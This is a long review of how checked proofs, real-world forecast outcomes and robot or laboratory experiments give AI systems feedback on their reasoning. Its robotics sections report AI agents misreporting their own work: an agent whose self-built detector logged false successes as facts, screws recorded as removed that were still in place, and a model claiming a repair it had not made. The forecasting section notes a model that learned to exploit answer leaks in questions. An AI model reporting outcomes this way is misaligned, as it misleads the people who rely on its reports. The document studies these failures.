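OpenAI used many AI agents that could communicate, read a stored copy of the internet and run code. It asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them this solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the effort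 began.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, estimates that one person thinking full-time would need 4,000 years to produce that many.

After the discovery, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the formal version and check it in Lean. Running code may have helped the agents test calculations during the search, but OpenAI does not describe how they used it. The company also does not disclose whether proof checking was part of the model's training.

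Lean establishes that the theorem is true, but not that OpenAI's written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof differs from the written one in important steps. At one point, the written proof limits the size of a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that mathematicians who want to rely on its argument must still check it in the usual way.

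### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. Prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers, and the hypothesis limits how far their count can differ from its expected value. Formally, it states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, have real part 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

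On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude that consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge did not publish a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day. People currently have to rely on proof checkers to know the proof is right.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They answered all four of Buzzard's questions. Mathlib, Lean's library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so nobody had to trust a definition written for this proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two programs confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages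 accepted it.

Claude wrote one of these checkers, con-leche, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). By Yin's standard of independence, a checker from the same source as the proof should count for little by itself. But con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. Lean's official kernel and checkers written by third parties gave the same result.

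On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Vakil had planned to post it a year later. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), an expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of the draft's release, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

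Checking may have played a larger part in finding the Riemann proof than it did for Navier–Stokes, but this is unclear. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine article by Konstantin Kakaes, which contrasts the months of expert guidance behind the Riemann proof with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. They probably had to test parts of such a long proof along the way to keep errors out, but this is an inference, and it doesn't show that Lean's results led them to the main idea.

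### Matrix multiplication and four-dimensional spheres

OpenAI proved in two parts that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. In October 2026 it published a faster method, and in November it proved that no method could do better. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier reported that the November release included a Lean formalisation of the exponent.

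A check could have helped more with the first half than with the second. A computer can test a proposed method for multiplying small grids, as AlphaEvolve's evaluator did, and count its multiplications. The second half rules out every possible method, so testing examples could suggest it was true but not prove it. It is unclear whether OpenAI's model used such tests during the search or learned from proof checking in training.

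On 4 December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the claim that if a smooth space can be continuously deformed into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere, it can also be matched to that sphere smoothly. A counterexample is called an exotic sphere, and any matching between it and the ordinary sphere leaves something like a crease.

The release contains six papers and a Lean proof that an exotic sphere exists. Yang (杨, 2026) reports in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* that the Lean proof takes a different route from the papers and leaves out some of their claims, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. OpenAI did not run Lean when it added the files to its public collection, although it may have done so earlier. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) notes that the files' review status was listed as "unchecked".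 Lean accepted the central theorem in a separate build, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

The table compares what is known about the role of checking in each case.

| Result | In training | During the search | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof's olympiad proofs | Lean's verdicts supplied the reward | Lean tested each step | Lean accepted the complete proofs |
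| AlphaEvolve's programs | No training | An evaluator scored each program | Anyone can test the results again |
| Navier–Stokes | Not disclosed | Agents could run code | Lean accepted a formal version |
| Riemann hypothesis | Unclear | Unclear | Several checkers accepted the proof |
| Exponent of 9/4 | Unclear | Unclear | Lean formalisation |
| Exotic four-dimensional sphere | Unclear | Unclear | Lean accepted one counterexample |

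The models behind the autumn results probably learned partly from checked answers, since RLVR is now standard. But those checks could have been answer keys and program tests, with little or no use of Lean, so AlphaProof remains the better evidence that a system can learn to reason from a proof checker's feedback. The autumn results are much more impressive than AlphaProof's and better show what AI can now discover.

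### How far the results exceed human reasoning

The autumn results include theorems that no person had managed to prove, so they clearly exceed human reasoning in one of the three senses. Buzzard had already written in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026) that language models were "solving hard problems which humans could not".

The Navier–Stokes and Riemann results show that AI systems can now solve problems that the best individual mathematicians had failed to solve, but they don't show how one model would compare with one mathematician working alone. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on the same equations, called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", as De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math*. But when the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, both played by the same rules with the same amount of time, whereas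 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and chose which problem to concentrate on. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the paper as the work of mathematicians and AI models together. The Riemann proof also depended on an expert's guidance.

The evidence for new methods is weaker still. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that mathematicians who examined the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture were struck by the model's patience and focus. Most experts had tried to prove the conjecture, and the few who looked for a counterexample probably would not have followed such a tedious path without some sign that it would work. The mathematicians who examined the disproof had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning, so they could judge the argument better than how the model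 found it.

Tao (2026) described similar progress on fluids. In September 2026 Alpöge and Buckmaster, with considerable help from AI, proved that a fluid without viscosity can break down under a smooth force. Earlier work had needed a rougher force. Tao explained that they had extended an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which repeatedly adds small, fine ripples to a flow. The larger motion amplifies the ripples until they dominate the flow.

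In November the pair went further than the prize problem requires and proved that a fluid with viscosity can break down without any outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof uses one of the approaches experts expected. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then turns it into an exact one. Tao's remarks don't apply to OpenAI's own proof, which OpenAI says differs significantly from the pair's September work.

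In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) attributes AI's progress in mathematics to extraordinary persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. This explanation fits the cases that mathematicians have been able to study, so the results are only weak evidence that AI reasons in an unfamiliar way. They are no less impressive for that, since a lot of human mathematics also combines known ideas.

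Patel also noted that AI had done best at tasks such as finding counterexamples. The Riemann proof came a week later, and it had to cover infinitely many zeros, so one clever example could not be enough. It is the best candidate for a new method, but the hardest to assess. From a first look, Tao thinks it uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of proposed links between number theory and other fields. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees most of the last 50 years of number theory in it. According to 虎嗅网, Claude's crucial suggestion was a chain of "theta lifts", an established technique for converting functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

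The proof may still combine these tools in a way that no mathematician would have considered, and the Lean and Mathlib communities expect it to contain new ideas. Its length is a poor guide to how many new ideas it contains. Hales reports that when AI formalised a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, the first version had about 500,000 lines and was later cut to about 200,000. Much of the Riemann proof could be similar padding, and mathematicians will have to work through it to tell which parts are new.

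## Training and testing on forecasts of real events

Forecasting is a useful test of reasoning because nobody can look up the result in advance, and it covers elections, wars and company results, where nothing like a proof exists. But an outcome is a less reliable check than Lean, which passes a correct proof every time. If someone weighs the evidence perfectly and gives an event a 60% chance, it still won't happen 40% of the time.

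### Scoring a probability

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is the −log p penalty from language model training with the sign reversed. If an event's true chance is 60%, a forecast of 60% earns on average

0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4 ≈ −0.67

and a forecast of 90% earns

0.6 × log 0.9 + 0.4 × log 0.1 ≈ −0.98

Scores nearer zero are better, so overconfidence worsens the score by about 0.31 per question. No forecast does better on average than 60%, the true chance. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true belief. Many natural rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the result, someone who believed the chance was 60% would do best by forecasting 100%.

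The Brier score, another proper rule, is

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In the example, forecasting 60% scores 0.24 on average and forecasting 90% scores 0.33.

Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, which a forecaster can achieve without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another who can tell which half of the days have a 10% chance of rain and which half have a 50% chance is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better score of 0.17. Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and this ability to tell cases apart.

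### Future-as-Label

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model on the results of real events. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose data-generation platform supplies this kind of training question. Their method has four steps:

1. **Cutoff.** An automated system freezes a collection of news articles at a certain date and writes a yes-or-no question about something that should be settled later.
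2. **Forecast.** The model, Qwen3-32B, receives only information from before the cutoff. It reasons about the question and gives a probability.
3. **Resolution.** A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later articles and decides whether the event happened. It never sees the forecasts. The researchers discard questions it can't settle with high confidence.
4. **Update.** The model makes four attempts at each question, and a version of GRPO strengthens those with above-average log scores.

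The events had all happened before training began, so nobody had to wait for them. They were in the future only for the model.

Suppose the four attempts give forecasts of 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The table shows each forecast's advantage, which is its log score minus the average log score of the four. The last column gives each forecast's average advantage if the event's true chance is 60%.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | On average |
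|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.28 | +0.59 | +0.07 |
| 60% | −0.09 | +0.36 | +0.09 |
| 70% | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| 90% | +0.31 | −1.02 | −0.22 |

Training on a single event often rewards overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. If it happens, a 90% forecast gets a larger reward than a 60% forecast. Over many such events, the 60% forecast gets the largest total reward, because the 90% forecast loses so much when the event doesn't happen.

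Turtel and colleagues left out standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later showed why this matters. In the table, scores vary much more when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the large penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. This changes the 90% forecast's average advantage from −0.22 to +0.20, so training would encourage that forecast. When Ye and colleagues trained models with and without the division, it made the models' probabilities too extreme but barely affected how often their favoured outcome was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

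Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and tested it on later ones. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting website Metaculus, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered it only to 0.239. A model from the same family with about seven times as many weights scored 0.211.

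That is a large improvement, but from a low starting point, since the untrained model had barely beaten a policy of always saying 50%.

### Open-ended questions, searching and repeated forecasts

Bad reasoning has a good chance of getting a yes-or-no question right. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 training questions with short answers. Another question, made the same way from a later article, was who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model had to answer each question and give the probability that its answer was right.

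Their reward had to encourage guessing as well as honest probabilities. An adapted Brier score gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated probability. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for giving no real answer. The model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for every right answer cut this to about 4% and improved accuracy, while calibration stayed about as good. On 302 test questions, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters.

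*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a model choose its own evidence during training, which neither of the previous systems did. The model could search the web, open pages and retrieve financial data before it made a forecast. The 2,113 training questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Training cut the average calibration error from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points, and the model made fewer searches.

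Afifi and colleagues emphasise that it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both, and the market price scored 0.189. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers had excluded those that traders considered nearly settled, but the market price was scored on the same questions.

Evidence also accumulates as an event approaches. Ye and colleagues had a model research each of 1,028 events at several dates, starting afresh each time, and scored every forecast against the result. Training on several dates per event lowered the Brier score on a set of later events from 0.731 to 0.626, while training on only one date per event lowered it to 0.668. (Many of the later events had more than two possible outcomes. The score adds up the squared errors for all of them, so it can exceed 1.) The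 additional dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the result, and least in the last three days. Even the best version had an average log score about 0.40 worse than the market crowd's.

### AI against professional forecasters

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI forecasting systems, or bots, answer new questions and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same ones. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of them and kept their forecasts hidden from the bots. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions and combined their forecasts, typically by taking the median.

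In the spring tournament, the bots scored −1.25 points per question against the professionals (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal performance. A year earlier, the score was −20.03. In the summer tournament, it was −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither the spring nor the summer gap was statistically significant, but the spring interval still allowed for a meaningful human advantage.

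Individual results favour people more clearly. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, but by summer only four did. Combining forecasts therefore seems to have helped the best bots more than the professionals. The ranking is slightly unfair to bots, because it is based on total points and some bots skipped questions. One bot finished fifteenth in spring after answering 71 of the 99 questions, though its average score per question would have put it fifth.

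Adding more bots to a team does not make up for weak ones. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Metaculus' *FutureEval* page estimates that a good program for directing a model's research improves its forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

Some forecasters take AI more seriously than they used to. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that language models probably couldn't compete with the best human forecasters a year earlier but are close now. De Neufville, who now works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks the models' main advantage is the amount of research they can do. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A person might rely on general judgment instead of doing an analysis that would take a week.

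### ForecastBench and the market price

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, combines dataset questions, about how series such as stock prices will change, with market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

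The human forecasts dated from July 2024, so the institute had to use statistical adjustments to compare performance on different questions. It acknowledged that this method becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells human forecasts, but its criticism is reasonable.

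A larger problem is that ForecastBench showed participants the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that copying this price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index for market questions, where always forecasting 50% scores 50. The institute's baseline models averaged about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it exactly. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than copying the price would have.

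Cassi's system scored 5.7 points more than a copier and the superforecasters scored 4.7 more, so both sets of forecasts seem to have contained information that the price did not. A stricter test compared entries with the price ten days later, when forecasts were due. Only these two of the 527 entries had a clear advantage, but Dominus estimates that chance alone would produce about two, so the evidence is not conclusive. It is somewhat more credible because others had singled out these two entries before Dominus ran the test.

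A forecaster who copies the market can't be more accurate than the market. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market. According to its written reasoning, the system had relied heavily on trackers of market expectations. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s percent. The superforecasters were right, though one correct forecast is weak evidence of better judgment.

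FutureEval gives a better comparison with people than ForecastBench does, because the professionals answered the same questions as the bots at the same time. ForecastBench has far more questions, and its scores, unlike FutureEval's, show how much each forecaster added to an existing crowd estimate.

### Why accuracy and profit differ

If AI can improve on market prices, it should be able to make money. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes meeting a startup founder who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. A second founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them but grants that the stock result could be luck. Both founders have something to sell, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it at a conference.

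Even genuine profits wouldn't prove that a forecaster is more accurate than the market. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60% and a market price of 50 cents. A forecaster who says 90% is less accurate than the market, with an expected Brier score of 0.33 against the market's 0.25. But because the forecast is above the market price, the forecaster buys the contract for 50 cents, and it is worth 60 cents on average.

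An accurate forecaster can also lose money, as in another of their examples:

| Outcome | True chance | Market price | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10 cents | 61% |
| B | 10% | 89 cents | 39% |
| C | 85% | 1 cent | 0% |

The forecast is poor, but its expected Brier score is better than the market's, mainly because the market is so wrong about B. However, the forecaster disagrees with the market most about A, and a trader who bets only on A pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5 cents.

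Gu and colleagues prove that a different betting strategy avoids this. For the Brier score, the trader buys every outcome whose forecast is above its price and sells every outcome whose forecast is below it, betting in proportion to the gap. Here the trader loses a little on A and C but gains much more by selling B. In a market with enough buyers and sellers, this strategy earns an expected profit whenever the forecaster has a better expected score than the market. The team, which includes a Kalshi employee, also traded real money on Kalshi for a month. The results were encouraging, but a month is too short to rule out luck.

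Trading fees can also make an accurate forecast unprofitable. Kalshi charges 1.75 cents for an immediate trade on a 50-cent contract, according to the trading instructions in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026). A bot that correctly values the contract at 51 cents would lose money on average by buying it. Gu and colleagues cite an AI trading leaderboard on which several systems forecast better than the market but every one lost money.

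### How a forecasting result can mislead

Training on past events is fast, but the answers can leak to the model. Search engines can restrict results by date, but publishers update old articles, and rankings can reflect what happened later. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly copies of the news instead of live search. They still found that over 40% of their selected questions contained the answer. A model trained on the unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

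The model's weights can leak answers too. Turtel and colleagues say their training events came after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff, but Chandak and colleagues note that its developer hasn't published a cutoff date. The weights came out in April 2025, so the model's original training data could have included reports of some test events from February and March. The model can't have memorized many of those outcomes, because it forecast so badly before the forecasting training.

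Strict filters can also leave a model with outdated evidence. In an example from Afifi and colleagues, a model had to forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected two pages the model tried to open, and much of its evidence concerned events from 2024 or earlier. The model put the probability at 20%. The meeting did not happen, so the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

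Separating skill from such luck takes many results. If every event has a true chance of 60%, a forecaster who always says 90% will score better on most questions than one who always says 60%. After ten independent questions, the overconfident forecaster still has about a 17% chance of being ahead on total log score. After 50, the chance is below 1%. Real questions are often related, as when one election settles several of them, so a hundred questions may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones would.

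More data can't remove chance from events. No forecaster can expect a Brier score below 0.24 on events that really are 60% likely, and nobody knows how much of politics or economics is unpredictable in this sense. If a model's score stops improving, the cause may be the model's limited ability or the randomness of the events.

Some forecasts can't be checked for years. Alexander asked two AI systems for the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake. The questions Turtel and colleagues used for training took from a few days to several weeks to settle, and success on those doesn't show that a model can forecast 14 years ahead.

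Researchers often use a model to determine what happened. Turtel and colleagues, who used Gemini for this, argue that its mistakes add noise but can't encourage the forecaster to game it, since Gemini isn't shown the forecasts. This prevents the most direct kind of gaming, such as persuasive wording, but consistent mistakes could still distort training. If the model determining outcomes tended to treat announced mergers as completed, the forecaster would learn to predict announcements rather than completed mergers. Gaps in news coverage have a similar effect, because an event that no outlet reports may count as not having happened.

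### Is better calibration better reasoning?

Much of the improvement in Future-as-Label could have come from better calibration alone. Before training, the gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies averaged 21.75 percentage points on the Metaculus questions, measured by sorting its forecasts into ten groups. Shifting each group by its average error would have cut the Brier score by at least 0.2175², or about 0.047, compared with the total fall of 0.068 after training. This correction uses hindsight, so it is somewhat generous, but it would have required no better understanding of any event.

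The training signal, the yes-or-no results of 5,120 questions, would fit into 640 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph. That is enough to teach a model general habits, such as how often announced plans fall through, but not much about how particular governments or companies work. The news articles contain far more information, but the reward doesn't directly teach the model their contents.

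Judging how strongly evidence supports a conclusion is part of reasoning. A doctor who is certain of every diagnosis reasons worse than one who knows which diagnoses are doubtful, even if both name the same diseases. Chandak and colleagues found that training a model on forecasting also improved its calibration on three tests of factual knowledge and academic reasoning, so the model had learned something more general than how often news events happen.

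Ye and colleagues tried to separate the effect of finding better evidence from the effect of using it better. They saved the articles the model found before and after training and gave both sets to other models. These models all forecast better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016 on the Brier score. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one was better by about 0.06. It was also better by 0.035 with no articles, which suggests that part of its improvement came from better default probabilities. The rest is probably better reasoning about evidence, which matters most for going beyond human forecasters.

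A reward based on real events doesn't push a model past human reasoning if the model is given a good human estimate. Afifi and colleagues found that every model they tested moved toward the crowd's forecast when it had the market price, and none reliably beat that forecast, so they hid the price during training. Real events determined the reward either way, but with the price available, the easiest way to earn the reward was to repeat the crowd's forecast.

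## Feedback from laboratories, robots and simulators

A system connected to a laboratory or a robot can cause events, while a forecaster has to wait for them. The system proposes an experiment or a program, observes the result in the physical world, and revises its proposal. It can also learn what causes what by changing one condition at a time.

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a small but complete example, in which the task was to reproduce the colour of a liquid by mixing dyes:

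1. The AI chose the amount of each dye.
2. A robot mixed them.
3. An instrument measured how much light the mixture absorbed at different wavelengths.
4. The AI compared the reading with the target and chose the next mixture.

Claude Opus 5 matched all three targets to within the instrument's accuracy. Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing experiments, matched two of them within 48 rounds. Each method had only one run per target, so the difference could be due to chance.

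### How physical tests differ from software tests

Programmers use much the same loop when they run a program, see what fails and fix it. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and factories. They argue that writing these programs is becoming easier, but trustworthy evidence about what the programs do is still hard to get.

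| | Software test | Robot trial | Laboratory experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Usually a little computing | Robot time, supervision and resetting the scene | Materials, instruments and skilled staff |
| Delay | Often seconds | Often minutes | Hours to weeks, sometimes years |
| Noise | Usually the same result each time | Friction, object positions and camera readings vary | Samples differ and instruments drift |
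| What decides success | Tests that come with the program | A person, a program or a model watching a video | A measurement and a threshold that somebody chose |

Because of the noise, one success proves little. A robot program that works 70% of the time will succeed three times in a row about a third of the time. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan note in *FailBench* (2026) that researchers typically compare robot systems on 20 to 30 trials, which is too few to tell the systems apart with confidence.

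Physical tests are also hard to repeat from the same starting point, because a robot that drops a glass can't undo the drop. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 28% of the time on a set of simulated robot tasks, and 53% of the time when it could save the state of the simulation and return to it at any point. With that ability, it often succeeded by retrying only the hard part of a task.

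Long delays can prevent a system from using feedback. In a simulated greenhouse, AI agents had one year to find the best climate for a crop. They planted everything in two batches, so nothing they measured during the season changed what they planted, and their final climate settings were close to a grower's standard ones.

### ASPIRE

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and several universities, shows how much detailed feedback can help a language model program robots. The model writes programs that call ready-made functions for seeing, planning and moving. When a program fails, the model can inspect what each function received and returned, along with images from just before and after the call.

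In one simulated task, a robot repeatedly failed to approach a radio on a table. The record showed that the robot had located the radio correctly, but the program was sending it to a spot too close to the table, so the planner blocked the move. The model rewrote the program to try several angles of approach, which worked. ASPIRE stores such a fix as a written note for other tasks only if a second agent can reproduce the success.

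On a set of simulated household tasks, the model succeeded 14% of the time without this feedback and 62% with both the feedback and the library of notes. Trying many varied programs raised the rate to 72%. Li and colleagues point out that the experiment added the feedback and the library together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In another experiment, which tested the library alone, success on ten longer tasks that the system had not practised rose from about 5% with an empty library to 31% with notes from 90 other tasks.

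The system got those results with Claude Opus 4.6. With Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, it reached 96–99% on the same tasks without the extra search, so the simulated tasks are now nearly solved.

Lu and colleagues also gave notes from simulation to a model programming a real two-armed robot, which had a different body and software. With the notes, the model's final program lifted a drink can in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 13 without them. For opening and pushing a drawer, it succeeded 11 times with the notes and never without them. In another test, GPT-6 Astra learned to turn a Rubik's Cube with the robot. It failed to solve the cube in its first 51 minutes but succeeded in the next two episodes, and the average time per turn fell from 17 minutes to 3. A person still had to provide initial guidance, scramble the cube and reset the scene.

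### Who decides whether it worked?

A single robotics experiment can produce thousands of attempts, so researchers often ask a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to judge them. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. They measured balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of successes recognised + share of failures recognised)

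The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Judges did well when they only had to see which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on parts making contact. The comparison didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Still, camera footage that doesn't show the point of contact would limit any model.

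A judge with a score of 0.77 might recognise 90% of successes and 64% of failures. If a robot succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, that judge accepts 18 successes and about 29 failures. Most of the attempts it accepts are therefore failures, and a system that learns from them may learn the wrong behaviour.

Li and colleagues describe one such case. An AI agent practising simulated robot tasks built its own success detector and adjusted it using 16 attempts. The detector then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent saved the results as facts and scored 4.6% on the final test, while two other runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

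A simulator can check success more directly, since it tracks the position of every object, but somebody still has to define success correctly. An audit of seven simulated benchmarks found 22 bugs. One check counted a bottle as placed in a bin when the robot had knocked it off the table. After the auditors' corrections, one method's score on a set of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, moving it from last place to first.

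An agent's own report cannot replace a check of the real outcome. In a study of a real machine for taking apart electric-vehicle batteries, 11 of 13 failures in one setting occurred because the agent recorded screws as removed when they were still in place.

### Models controlling equipment

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) compared nine general-purpose models on six tasks in which they controlled real robot arms directly, for example by choosing where the gripper should go. In October 2026 the models were not yet precise or efficient enough to complete the tasks in a practical number of actions. But performance doubled about every 54 days between July and October, and the lowest cost of running the tasks fell by a factor of 6.2.

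Supporting software can already make models much more capable. AMP1, a system that Li and colleagues discuss, lets a model control a robot arm by writing Python code. With Claude Opus 5.5, it succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across twelve real tasks, and in 94 of 108 without automatic recovery from robot errors. The tasks were different, so the scores don't show how much of the advantage came from the software.

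Other recent benchmarks use recordings or simulations instead of live equipment. Researchers can't reset live hardware or copy it at scale, so the 37 tasks in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) use virtual instruments that replay measurements from real experiments on quantum materials. In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks such as laboratory work and building with LEGO, using simulators in place of robots. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did best overall, but models often missed errors of a few millimetres. In one case, Opus 5 reported that it had repaired a structure whose supporting bricks were still about 7 centimetres out of place.

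A failed attempt doesn't always mean that the reasoning was wrong. In the simulated weighing tasks of *Labference* (2026), a system driven by a GPT model chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. Judging it only by the final result would have underestimated its reasoning. Scientists have the same problem when an experiment fails, since the cause may be a wrong hypothesis or a contaminated sample.

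### AI proposals tested at the bench

Proteins provide some of the clearest tests of AI-designed experiments. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do. A laboratory can make a proposed binder and measure whether it attaches, without relying on anyone's opinion of the design.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported results for 1,320 binders that Claude models had designed for 15 targets. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude succeeded on 14 of the targets. Anthropic had excluded a sixteenth target, along with its 120 designs, because the protein clumped together and gave no usable measurement.

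People chose the targets, wrote the instructions and supplied existing design tools. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. One of them, Adaptyv Bio, didn't know which model had produced each design, which protected its measurements from bias. But Anthropic had taken the targets from earlier public competitions and benchmarks, so the models may have read about previous solutions.

Most proposed protein binders fail to bind their targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic estimates a typical success rate of 10–15%. Of 3,532 earlier designs that Anthropic used to test its selection methods, 391 bound, or about 11%. Specialised models can do far better on some problems. *Latent-X* (2025) reports that over 90% of its designs for one class of small, ring-shaped molecules bound their targets.

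The success rate per target can be much higher than the success rate per design. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, twenty designs give about a 90% chance of at least one success. Claude's success on 14 of 15 targets therefore doesn't mean that most of its designs worked. Binding is also far from enough to make a medicine, which has to be safe and effective in people.

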